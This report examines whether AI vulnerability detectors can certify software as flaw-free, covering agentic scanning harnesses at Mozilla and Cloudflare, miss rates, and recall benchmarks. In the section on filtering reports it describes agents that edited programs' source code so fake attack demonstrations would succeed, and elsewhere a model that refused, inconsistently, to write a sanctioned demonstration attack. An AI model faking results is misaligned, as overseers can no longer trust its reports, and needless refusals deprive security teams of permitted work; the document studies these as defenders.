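# Can AI-based vulnerability detection certify that a system has no security flaws left?

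## What would it mean to certify that a system has no security flaws?

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can use to break one of a system's security rules, for instance to read private files or take control of the machine. People have long searched for these faults by reading code and running automated tests on it. AI models now search for them too, and are good at it. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) reported fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had found in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities across operating systems, browsers and other software.

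Certifying a product means vouching, on the record, that it meets a stated requirement. The question here is whether an AI system that finds flaws this well could also support a certificate that a program has none left, so that a hospital or bank could rely on the program because a scan found no flaws.

Mozilla's team holds that defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all. Saxe (2026) answers in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* that nobody can infer this from searches that stop finding defects. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer tool curl, asks in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) how anyone would know if a project did reach zero bugs.

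### The basic terms

Standard definitions of a vulnerability depend on a rule, called a security policy. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from a centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, defines the term as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists more than a dozen definitions, five of which also mention a security policy.

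A vulnerability need not come from any single line of code. Black, Kass and colleagues (2011), in *Source Code Security Analysis Tool Functional Specification Version 1.1*, give the example of a login system that accepts weak passwords and never locks an account after repeated wrong guesses. The vulnerability is the combination, which lets an attacker keep guessing until a password works. They reserve the word "weakness" for code that may or may not lead to trouble. Some weaknesses never do. Aitel and Geer (2025) point out in *AI and Secure Code Generation* that a web server can contain faulty code that poses no real risk because no attacker can get malicious data to it.

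A detector is any tool that searches a system for vulnerabilities. A crude one might list every place where a program copies text without first checking its length. This report is mainly about detectors that use AI models to read the code and run experiments on it.

Detectors make two kinds of error. NIST's *False Positive* entry defines a false positive as "an alert that incorrectly indicates that a vulnerability is present". For example, a tool might flag a copying step even though an earlier line has already cut the text to a safe length. A false negative is a vulnerability that is present but that the tool does not report. A tool that flags everything questionable wastes its users' time, but one that flags only near-certainties misses more vulnerabilities. For a certificate, false negatives matter far more. Under the glossary of Black and colleagues, however, an unreported weakness does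 not count as a false negative if the tool never claimed to cover that class of weakness. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a tool as having no false negatives even if a buyer's program is full of flaws the tool doesn't cover. In what follows, any vulnerability that the detector fails to report counts as a miss.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do and must never do. Saxe describes a database of medical records that only doctors with US citizenship may see, but the program also lets in nurse practitioners with US citizenship. The rule about doctors belongs in the specification. It appears nowhere in the code, so someone who has only the code cannot tell whether the nurses' access is a flaw or a feature.

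A threat model states what attackers can see and control, and what resources they have. The developers of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, exclude attackers who already have physical access to the computer. Under Chromium's *Security FAQ*, someone who sits down at a user's machine and loads a malicious browser extension has not exploited a security bug. But someone who finds a way to install the same extension without direct access to the user's profile may well have. The harm to the user could be identical, so whether something counts as a security bug depends partly on which attackers the developers have decided the browser must withstand.

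### Showing a flaw and showing that there is none

One working attack proves that a program has a flaw. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its tight security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it, and anyone with an unpatched copy could confirm this by rerunning the attack. The proof doesn't depend on how the attack was found, so even a detector that is wrong nine times out of ten proves a flaw when it reports an attack that works.

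No single example can prove that a program has no flaws. The claim covers every input that anyone might send, every state the program might be in when the input arrives, and every environment in which it might run. Anyone who accepts the claim is relying on the search behind it, so they need to know how good that search was.

The inputs alone are usually too many to test. Suppose a function accepts a single 64-bit value, an ordinary size for a number in a modern computer, and works for every value except one. There are 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 18 quintillion. A tester who tries a million per second would need about 585,000 years to try them all, and would have about one chance in 585,000 of finding the bad one in a year. A million machines could finish in seven months, but if the function took a second 64-bit value, they would need about ten billion billion years.

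*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs on 1960s hardware, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform hardly any of those multiplications in its working life, but its users need every one to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up. Dijkstra's corollary, which programmers have repeated ever since, was that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

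The claim that testing can never show the absence of bugs is a little too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that when a function has a finite set of inputs, trying all of them proves it correct. A function of one 8-bit value has only 256 cases, which a laptop can run almost instantly. Dijkstra's argument is also about testing a mechanism as a black box, by feeding in values and checking the outputs. He proposed looking inside the mechanism and reasoning about its structure.

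The 585,000 years are a limit on blind testing, so they don't apply to AI detectors, which read the code. If a line plainly skips the password check whenever the input equals the bad 64-bit value, a competent reader will spot it in seconds. But a reader who finds that obvious trap may still miss a subtler one. Black and colleagues cite a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which implies that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible piece of code, whether the code has a given kind of weakness. The theorem doesn't rule out settling the question for one particular program.

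The states a program can be in make the space larger still. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. According to Anthropic, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the flaw. A test can miss such a flaw if it runs the line without the particular memory contents that make it fail. Fuzzing, which runs a program on masses of automatically generated inputs, has this limitation. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) explain in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* that fuzzing gives assurance about the program in use only on the assumption that the program will never enter a state it did not visit during the fuzzing. They judge the probability of that to be "vanishingly small" for any program of real size.

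A program's security also depends on the environment it runs in. Spectre, disclosed in January 2018, is an attack that exploits the way modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and executing them early. This early execution leaves traces in the processor's fast memory, and an attacker can measure small differences in timing to work out secrets that the program never printed or sent. Aitel and Geer stress that Spectre arose from pieces of software and hardware that each looked correct, rather than from one faulty line. In 2016, a detector that caught every coding mistake in a program's source code could have reported nothing, even though the program could still leak secrets this way.

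### Four claims behind the word "secure"

Someone who calls a program secure after a scan may mean any of these:

- Nothing was found.
- Few flaws probably remain.
- No flaw of a named kind exists, under named assumptions.
- No flaw of any kind exists.

"Nothing was found" describes the result of a search, and it can be true even if the detector was poor or was run on the wrong folder. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, observes that a system with no known vulnerability might be secure, or might have one that nobody has found yet. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but no length of uneventful use could show that the password was safe from guessing. It is more careful to state only what the search covered. Black and colleagues take similar care with their own tool specification, writing that the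 use of a tool that meets it does not guarantee code free of weaknesses.

The claim that few flaws probably remain is an estimate, and it needs evidence about what the search missed. A large number of fixed flaws is not enough by itself. Aitel and Geer argue that removing one bug out of six is a real improvement, while removing one out of 6,000 is irrelevant, and the person fixing the bug may not know which case applies. Stenberg suggests watching the age of newly reported vulnerabilities. If the tools had removed nearly all of curl's old flaws, new reports should concern recently written code, and the rate of fixes should drop. In April 2026, neither the age of reported vulnerabilities nor the rate of fixes had started to fall. Stenberg concluded that curl was not close to zero flaws, while conceding that one project is weak statistical evidence.

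Even a good estimate of this sort is far from showing that no flaws remain. Dijkstra points out that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the probability that the whole program is correct is something like pᴺ. With 1,000 components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, one is faulty on average, which most people would call few, yet the chance that the whole program is correct is only about 37%. Still, having few flaws is good enough for many purposes. A 2007 internet security glossary, quoted by InterPARES Trust, says that most systems have vulnerabilities and that this does not make them too flawed to use.

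A stricter claim is that a system has no flaw of a named kind, under named assumptions. For example, one might claim that no input shorter than one megabyte can make a certain program write outside its own memory, provided that the compiler and the processor behave as documented. Exhaustive testing can establish such a claim for a tiny function, and a mathematical proof sometimes can for larger programs. Murray and van Oorschot distinguish three meanings of "security", and this claim fits the one they think many academics prefer: withstanding every attack that is feasible for an attacker with specified powers of computation and observation. The other two are withstanding the attacks that people actually carry out over a fixed period, and withstanding all possible attacks.

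The claim that "no flaw of any kind exists" means that a system can withstand all possible attacks, which is probably how a non-expert would understand the certification. This claim has a problem even before anyone looks for evidence. A vulnerability lets someone break a rule, so the claim that there are none has no definite content until somebody specifies the rules.

*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) argues that three familiar rules are not enough to define a security flaw. The rules are that attackers should not read what they should not read, change what they should not change, or disrupt the service for others. These rules depend on the word "should" but don't define it. Applied to Saxe's medical database, they forbid the nurses to read the records if the nurses should not read them, which doesn't settle whether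 the nurses' access is a flaw.

A certifier cannot check a system against security rules that nobody has thought of yet. In 2018 Google shipped Android 9 with a tool called Markup, which let users crop images. In 2023 researchers found that the tool only marked the unwanted part as cropped and left its data in the file, so someone who shared a cropped photograph of a credit card might also have shared the digits they had cropped out. Böhme uses the case to show that some behaviour looks like a security flaw only in hindsight. CERT/CC's definition includes violations of "implicit" policies, so Markup arguably had a vulnerability from its first day. But a certifier could have read every line of the code in 2018 without finding a violation of any written rule.

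A certificate must also limit what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. Hardly any system is secure against someone who guesses every password on the first try or bribes the administrator, so a certificate that covered such attackers would almost always be false, whatever the scan found. Excluding them gives the certificate a threat model, which readers need to see.

Herley defines Y as the set of systems that will avoid every bad outcome, and G as the set of systems that meet a list of stated goals. An examiner can check whether a system is in G, but nobody can ever observe that it is in Y, because that depends on a future with no end date. Observers can only see a successful attack, which shows that the system is not in Y. The certifier hopes that every system in G is also in Y, and an attacker refutes this by breaking a system in G with a method that the goals left out. This has happened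 to seL4, a small operating-system kernel with some of the strongest evidence of security that anyone has produced. Its developers had a mathematical proof that it kept secrets according to its stated policy, but Spectre got round the proof through timing, which the policy had not covered.

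## How does an AI detector search code, and what does it mean when it finds nothing?

Most AI detectors now work as agents. A language model reads some code, runs a command and uses the result to choose its next step, sometimes continuing for hours. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the code and tools and filters what the model reports. A real flaw can get lost at every stage, so how strongly a clean scan suggests that the code is secure depends on these details.

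Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, from May 2026, reports that the team first had older models such as GPT-4 read risky code and point out flaws, but this produced too many false alarms to be practical. The team's newer harness has the model test for the flaws it suspects. The harness picks a source file, tells the model that the file contains a bug, and lets the model write web pages that might trigger it. It then opens those pages in a specially prepared copy of Firefox. If the browser fails in a way that indicates a bug, a second agent checks the result, and the finding is then checked for duplicates and sent to Mozilla's engineers.

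### Choosing where to look

Firefox has tens of thousands of files, too many for a long search of each. *How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos* (Vo, 2026), which draws on an interview with Mozilla's Brian Grinstead, explains that a model first gives each file two scores. One is for how likely the file is to contain a memory-safety flaw, a fault that makes a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and the other is for how easily a web page can reach the code. Files with high scores are searched first. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, used a single score from 1 to 5, where a file that only defines constants might get a 1.

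Ranking files is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but the scores are guesses, and the search may never reach a flaw in a low-scoring file. Mozilla's first score also covers only memory safety, so a file whose one fault is a wrong permission check is unlikely to rank high. However, Carlini and colleagues think models can search essentially every important file, including those that people skip because they assume somebody has already checked them. Their example is a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system.

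Some flaws arise from the way two programs interact, so no single file contains them. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a scanner that the internet company runs on its own code. An agent searching one repository cannot see how other programs use that code, and Cloudflare found more flaws in these connections than one might expect. When the scanner finds a flaw that outsiders could reach through another program, it now searches that program too.

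### Guessing at a flaw and testing the guess

To focus the model's search, the prompt in Mozilla's harness states that a file contains a bug, whether or not it does. If the model finds nothing, that shows only that its guesses failed.

An AI detector may find a flaw only after many failed attempts. Firefox had a 15-year-old flaw in its handling of the HTML element that captions a group of form fields. Triggering it took a delicate combination of unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser. According to Vo, the agent failed thirteen times before it caused a crash on the fourteenth attempt, so a harness that stopped after ten would have recorded nothing.

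An agent also has to hypothesize a flaw before it can test for it. Cloudflare found that ordinary coding agents pursue one hypothesis at a time and fill their context window, the text a model can handle at once, after covering a small part of a large codebase. An hour into a session, a model could lose track of bugs it had found earlier that morning. Cloudflare now stores all findings in a database and gives each agent a job small enough to fill less than a quarter of its context window.

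An agent with the right idea may still be unable to build the test. Cloudflare's agents can file a request when they lack a tool, and they have done so 25,472 times across 128 repositories. One agent asked for a FreeBSD virtual machine to confirm an attack. The harness reruns the task once a person supplies what was missing. Mozilla's agents found some workarounds themselves. To test one flaw, an agent simulated a malicious server for looking up web addresses, and to test another it altered the browser's colour picker to behave as if a user had just chosen a colour.

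The model may also refuse a request. Cloudflare reported in May 2026 that a model confirmed several serious memory bugs but then refused to write a demonstration attack. The same request could get a different response on another run.

### What the bug oracle can register

A bug oracle is an automatic check for whether a program misbehaved during a test. Mozilla's main one is AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to a program so that it stops with an error as soon as it accesses the wrong memory. For example, a program that sets aside room for ten numbers and then reads an eleventh might normally pick up a leftover value and keep running. With AddressSanitizer, it stops and reports exactly where the error occurred. Mozilla (2021) had already set up AddressSanitizer and several related tools for fuzzing, including one that detects parallel tasks interfering with each other. The AI harness builds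 on that system.

The oracle is excellent for memory errors. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 Firefox bugs Anthropic submitted using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were real, though Anthropic notes that some did not affect security.

But many bugs don't involve invalid memory access. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) describes one in a library for matching patterns in text. One pattern should match either a lone "b" or any character followed by "abb". Given the text "zabb", an older version of the library returned "b", although the whole text matches. The program didn't crash, so AddressSanitizer would not have reported an error. Someone else's general-purpose fuzzer had missed the bug because it couldn't check whether an answer was correct. matklad recommends comparing each answer with that of a second, simpler program that does the same job.

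*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes rules that every program should follow from rules specific to one program. Every program should stay within its own memory, so one oracle can check this for all of them. "Every voter can only vote once" is a rule for voting software, so somebody has to write a check for it.

A model can try to write that check itself. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, built an agent that infers what code should do and tests whether it does, and they found bugs in several of the most popular Python packages. The weak point is inferring what the code should do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses "logic bug" for behaviour that breaks a program's implicit rules. In Anthropic's tests, a model reviewing code found 11 of 21 such bugs unaided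 and 20 once researchers told it the rules, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

### Filtering the reports

Mozilla's harness discards any suspected bug that the agent cannot reproduce, because open-source projects had been receiving AI-written bug reports that looked right but were wrong. Each report took almost no effort to generate but a good deal of an engineer's time to refute. Cloudflare similarly treats a finding as fake if it has no working demonstration.

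Agents sometimes fake the demonstration as well. Both companies caught agents editing a program's source code so that an attack would succeed. Mozilla has a separate verifier agent look for such tricks, and Cloudflare runs every demonstration on the original code.

Discarding every suspicion that agents can't reproduce also removes some real flaws. Suppose agents report 100 suspicions, of which 40 are correct, and they can reproduce 32 of the 40 and none of the rest. The filter spares the engineers 60 false alarms but also discards eight real flaws, and nobody will notice, because those eight look just like the false alarms.

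Faults that depend on timing are especially hard to reproduce. Antithesis, a software-testing company, discusses a bug that had been in the database program SQLite since 2010 and occurs only when operations overlap within a very short time. SQLite's developers never managed to trigger it in normal use, and they had to add code that forces the right conditions before they could verify their fix. If an agent had suspected this bug, it would probably have failed to demonstrate it in the original program, and a strict filter would have dismissed the report.

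Some filters are less strict. Cloudflare's figures include a category for findings that seem plausible but need a person to reproduce them. Mozilla requires a reproducible failure, but it generally doesn't build a full attack to test whether the flaw can be exploited. If AddressSanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error, Mozilla assumes that someone could exploit them with enough effort and rates the flaw as serious. The team says this lowers the risk of wrongly dismissing a flaw as harmless and leaves more time for finding and fixing others.

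Experiments on the same browser support this policy. In early 2026 Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to turn Firefox flaws into working attacks, and it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working attacks. The flaws were the same, so a team that had dismissed them because no one had a working attack would soon have regretted it.

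Filters for importance have a similar problem. In the last step of Anthropic's harness, a fresh agent judges whether each report is "real and interesting", which removes valid bugs that hardly anyone would run into. But importance can be hard to judge from the code. Carlini and colleagues write that they might at first have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw, because FreeBSD has a standard defence against such attacks. Only the attempt to build an attack showed that the defence did not apply to that code.

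The next step is to check for duplicates. Cloudflare's software merged 5,442 of 13,841 findings into others as duplicates, and the company says that deciding whether two complex flaws have the same cause is hard enough to need dedicated agents. If the software wrongly merges two flaws, engineers may fix one and mark both as resolved.

People then review the reports, but there are too few reviewers. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726. Human review can also catch flaws that the agents missed. Vo describes a case in which an agent proposed a correct fix for one spot in Firefox, and an experienced engineer recognised the same mistake in several related places.

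### The chance of getting through every step

The losses add up quickly. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the harness searches the file with a certain flaw. If it does, there is a 0.7 chance that the model thinks of the flaw, then a 0.8 chance that it builds a test that sets off the oracle, and finally a 0.9 chance that the filters let the report through. The chance that all four happen is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45.

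This harness does fairly well at each step but still misses the flaw more often than it reports it. A better model that proposed the flaw as a possibility 90% of the time would raise the overall chance of reporting it only to 58%. If the oracle cannot detect the flaw, that chance is zero whatever the model.

These numbers are invented. Cloudflare declines to state a real miss rate for its scanner, because nobody has a list of every bug in a codebase to check the scanner against.

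### Running the search again

AI detectors give different results each time, so an obvious remedy is to scan more than once. Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities*, the manual for a scanning tool, says that two scans of the same code can produce different findings. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*, a 2025 study by a company that sells code scanners, reports 3, 6 and then 11 findings from three runs of the same prompt on one application. Cloudflare estimates that one run finds about half of what several runs find together, and that those tend to be the simpler bugs.

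If one run finds a flaw with probability p, it misses the flaw with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.45, ten runs would find the flaw more than 99% of the time. But this assumes the runs are independent at every step. If the harness ranks the files once and reuses the list, the 0.1 chance that it leaves out the relevant file applies to all ten runs together. The chance of finding the flaw can then never exceed 90%.

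Flaws also differ in how easy they are to find. A program might have 100 flaws, 80 with p = 0.3 and 20 with p = 0, perhaps because the oracle cannot register them. On average, the first run finds 24 flaws. Ten runs find about 78, because 80 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 78, and the next ten add only about two more. By then a scan almost always finds nothing, even though the 20 flaws with p = 0 are still in the program.

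If a program had only the 80 findable flaws, the scans would produce the same pattern of results, with 24 finds at first and hardly any by the end, but this program really would be almost free of flaws. Nobody could distinguish the two programs using the scans alone. Saxe similarly compares hunting for bugs to fishing in a murky lake, an analogy he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake. When the fish stop biting, the lake may be empty, or you may need a net to catch the fish that remain.

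A detector can also miss a flaw because p, the chance that a single run finds it, is very small. Carlini and colleagues ran their harness on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and found the 27-year-old crash and several dozen other things. The run that found the crash cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a flaw, ten runs will miss it 99% of the time, and a thousand runs will still miss it 37% of the time.

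Changing the detector can reveal more flaws than rerunning the same one. Cloudflare reports that different models each find a different share of the bugs in the same code. A flaw that one model always misses may be easy for another to find, and a new oracle or a different way of choosing files may also reveal missed flaws. In the imaginary program, if a second model had p = 0.3 for half of the 20 hidden flaws, ten runs would find nearly all of those ten. Finding the other ten would require another change to the detector.

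### Rules that are not in the code

Even an exhaustive search of the code will miss some flaws. Saxe's medical database, for example, gives nurse practitioners access, but the hospital's rule against this appears nowhere in the code.

Suppose an agent reads the line that grants nurse practitioners access to records. The line looks deliberate, and nurse practitioners in many hospitals do need that access. The agent could log in as one and open a record, but the program wouldn't crash, and the agent would have no grounds for calling the result wrong. Cloudflare's harness requires an agent to name the attacker and the boundary the attack crosses before it files a report, and this agent could not name a boundary.

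Saxe calls such flaws hard bugs, because finding them requires understanding what the software is for and who should have which permissions. Memory errors are the classic easy bugs in this sense, even when the code is subtle, and Saxe expects cheap superintelligent AI to find and fix them with little human help. Finding a hard bug may require information that only hospital staff know, or even a decision that nobody has made yet, such as whether nurse practitioners should have access.

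Models can still infer a good deal about what code is meant to do. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview reliably distinguished the intended behavior of code from its actual behavior, and it discovered several ways to get past login pages without a password. But the purpose of a login page is common knowledge, unlike one hospital's rule about nurse practitioners. Giving the agent more documents would help in some cases. Cloudflare has an agent that consults the company's wiki, issue tracker and configuration files, though it uses them to judge flaws that other agents have already reported. If the hospital had put its rule on a wiki, a detector with access to that wiki would at least have a chance of finding code that breaks the rule.

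The same problem affects the threat model. In Cloudflare's harness, an agent reads the code and writes the threat model. If that agent overlooks a kind of attacker, such as an employee who has just changed jobs and kept their old access, the later agents may never test for that attacker.

### How fuzzers and rule-based tools differ

A fuzzer tests a program without understanding it, so it can miss flaws like the one in FFmpeg. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into numbered slices and records which slice each part of the picture belongs to. In that record, the number 65,535 means "no slice here". Slices are numbered from zero, so if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 of them, the last real slice also gets that number. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of the picture and writes outside its memory. Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so a fuzzer that makes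 random changes to them is very unlikely to produce such a frame. A reader of the code who notices that the numbers clash can build one directly.

Mozilla's AI harness and its fuzzers both rely on AddressSanitizer, so a flaw that causes no memory error can get past both of them.

Rule-based static analysis examines code without running it and reports every place that matches a fixed pattern, such as a database query built from text that a user typed. The same version of the tool always gives the same report on the same code, so a clean report always means that none of its rules matched. The code may still have flaws, because designers often leave out checks that would raise too many false alarms. A clean report guarantees that a given kind of flaw is absent only if the analysis is sound for that kind, meaning that it never declares a program free of the flaw when the program has it.

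Anthropic recommends running its AI scanner alongside such tools. AI agents may not use them on their own, even when they have access to them. Cloudflare connected Semgrep's rule-based scanner to its harness, but the agents that search for flaws never used it in a month of runs.

### When the report comes back empty

An empty report can also mean that the scan broke down. Cloudflare found that an error message from the AI provider can look like a normal reply, so a harness that doesn't check for such errors logs a failed run as a success. In some setups, the protected environment where agents try out attacks failed to start and gave no warning. Cloudflare now labels any hunt that finds nothing as "shallow" and automatically runs it again. When a hunt ends suspiciously fast, Cloudflare considers a crashed component more likely than clean code.

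Anyone who wants to rely on a clean scan therefore needs a record of what the detector did. Reports from Anthropic's scanning tool list what it did and did not examine, the exact version of the code, and how thorough the scan was. Logs of the detector's attempts are even more useful. Security researchers had broken out of Firefox's sandbox, the confined area that runs web pages, by tampering with basic objects that the browser's more privileged code relies on. Mozilla then locked those objects by default. When its engineers later read the detector's logs, they saw that the model had tried this route many times and failed because of the lock. Those failures are evidence that the defence works against that kind of attack. Mozilla's engineers still don't claim to have found every flaw in Firefox, and they also planned to start scanning each new change to its code.

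## How many flaws do AI detectors miss?

People can measure how often a detector raises false alarms fairly easily, by checking its reports. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the suspected flaws its models have found in software, which stood at 37,966 on 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. But nobody could learn how many flaws the models missed by reviewing the other 31,590, because the count includes only what the models reported.

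Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, describe the same difficulty with Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler has changed what code does. They could study false alarms by inspecting each error Alive2 reported, but to study missed alarms they needed pairs of functions that behaved differently, which good compilers rarely produce. So they generated a random function, altered it slightly, ran both versions and kept the pair only if the results differed. If Alive2 accepted the pair as equivalent, it had missed an error.

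Researchers can test an AI detector on code with known flaws, without telling it what they are, and measure the share it finds. This share is the detector's recall on that test. They can also scan one product repeatedly and ask which of the flaws found later an earlier scan should have caught.

### A test with 21 known bugs

Pogorelec describes how such a test worked in Anthropic's December 2026 study of logic bugs, where the model scored 11 out of 21. The researchers collected 21 bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database program SQLite, eight in image-png (a library for PNG images), and four in the compression tools zstd and Brotli. For each bug, the model received the source code from before the repair and had three attempts, with up to 1,000 inputs per attempt. The researchers ran the inputs through the faulty and repaired programs, and the model got credit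 for the bug if any input gave different results.

The comparison covered four methods, all using Claude Mythos 5. In agentic code review, the model reads the code and tests suspected flaws. With informal correctness proofs, it tries to argue that the code always obeys its rules, and a step in the argument that fails points to a possible bug. The other two methods combine the model with an older tool. One uses a fuzzer, and the other uses a symbolic execution engine, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that would send the program down a particular path.

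The researchers tried each method twice, first giving the model only the code and then also telling it the rule that the bug broke.

| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution driven by a model | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

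The two simpler methods did far better. In the last trial, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code once it had the rules, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them.

Telling the model the rule nearly doubled the number of bugs it found through code review. Part of that gain may come from knowing where to look, since a rule about image widths points to the code that handles widths. Still, the model could evidently follow most of this code but lacked a statement of what the code was supposed to do. This makes certification harder for most software, which has no written specification.

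Newer models did much better on the harder version of the test. Using agentic code review and only the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, missing six (29%). Anyone who had relied on Opus 4.5 to clear these four programs would have left at least 16 bugs in them.

The 71% is Mythos 5.2's recall on these 21 bugs, and it isn't a reliable estimate of the model's recall in general. Even if the 21 were a random sample of all logic bugs, such a small sample would give a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 89%. The sample isn't random, because somebody had already found every bug in it. Many logic bugs are also harmless to security, and a model might be better or worse at finding the harmful ones.

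The scoring was generous in that a model could submit a thousand inputs without knowing which of them, if any, exposed the bug. The researchers had the repaired program and could use it to pick out the right one. Someone scanning new software has no repaired version, so the model would have to recognise for itself when an input exposed a bug, and it might not. On the other hand, a model that correctly described a bug got no credit if it couldn't build an input to trigger it.

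### Why finding a known flaw is easier

A detector's results on known flaws may not show much about its recall, the share of all flaws that it finds. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a model OpenAI announced in November 2026, reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux and built working attacks for 948 of them. Someone else had already found these flaws, so the figures don't show how many of the 1,724 the model would have found by itself.

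Tests that supply only the relevant code have a milder version of this problem. AISLE, a security company, showed that cheaper models could identify some of the same flaws as Mythos Preview when given the right code. *AI agents vs code vulnerabilities*, a developer's response, accepts the result but objects that such a test begins after most of the search is over. In a browser with tens of thousands of files, choosing the right function is a large part of the job. A model that recognises a flaw in 50 lines of code may never read those lines during a real scan.

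In a better test, the model gets the whole project and no hints. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), from the blog *I've done some things*, describes a small test of this kind. It uses nine flaws that Mythos Preview had found, each in the version of the code just before the repair. The author first checked that Claude Opus 4.7 could understand each flaw when pointed straight to it, then tested whether models could find it without hints. This separates searching from understanding. However, the selection excludes any flaw too subtle for Mythos Preview to find or for Opus to understand, so the test can rank other models against Mythos Preview but can't show what Mythos Preview missed.

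The pattern-matching experiment described earlier has a similar weakness. The developer matklad wrote a fuzzer that caught the bug, but calls this very weak evidence, because matklad knew exactly which bug to look for and that fuzzers could find it. More interestingly, before the fuzzer reached that bug, it found a different one in the same version of the library that matklad wasn't looking for.

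### Leaked answers and unlabelled flaws

A model may also have seen the answers in its training data, because projects usually publish their repairs, often with an explanation. If a model remembers eight of a test's 20 flaws from published repairs and finds half of the other twelve by studying the code, it scores 14 out of 20, or 70%, although its recall on new flaws would be 50%. To check for this, Anthropic's researchers asked each model about all 21 logic bugs without showing it the code. *Will It Mythos?* instead uses flaws that became public after the models' training data ended.

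A flawed test can greatly overstate how well a detector works. In a 2024 test, a model that had scored 68% on an older collection of vulnerable functions scored only 3% on a new one, PrimeVul, by a measure that combines recall with the accuracy of the reports. PrimeVul had more accurate labels, and none of its test functions also appeared in the training data. A buyer who saw only the 68% score could not have known that it was nearly worthless. The model was tiny by today's standards and only classified functions, so its scores are weak evidence about current agents.

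Nobody knows all the flaws in a real program, so researchers can count only the flaws that somebody has labelled. If a program has 20 labelled flaws and a detector finds 18, its measured recall is 90%. But the program might have another 180 flaws that nobody has labelled, and if the detector finds 30 of those, its true recall is 48 out of 200, or 24%. The researchers may record the 30 extra reports as false alarms. Recall is also likely to be lower on the unlabelled flaws because people tend to find the easier ones first.

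Researchers who plant flaws in a program can count how many of those a detector misses, but not how many of the program's original flaws it misses. DARPA, a US military research agency, planted flaws for the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The competitors' systems found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three-quarters of them, along with 18 real ones. Nobody could say how many more real flaws the programs contained. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to spot than programmers' own mistakes.

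### Does the same flaw stay visible when the code changes?

Another way to test a detector is to rewrite a program without changing what it does. Renaming a variable from "length" to "x7" doesn't remove a memory error, so a detector that bases its result on what the code does should give the same result for both versions. If the result changes, the detector was relying partly on superficial features such as variable names, and its recall on one version of a program may not carry over to another.

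In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah and colleagues (2024) found that changing the names of functions or variables caused leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, to give wrong answers in 26% of cases. Adding library functions did so in 17%.

Those models are several generations old and judged code without running it. A current agent can support its report with an attack that crashes the program, whatever the variables are named. This protects against false alarms better than against misses, because the agent won't test for a flaw if an unfamiliar name or layout keeps it from suspecting one. Comparing its reports on several equivalent versions of a program would at least expose the flaws it finds in some versions but misses in others.

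### Firefox, scanned again and again

Because tests have limits, it makes sense to look at what happens when people scan the same product with one detector after another. Firefox has an unusually open record of such scans.

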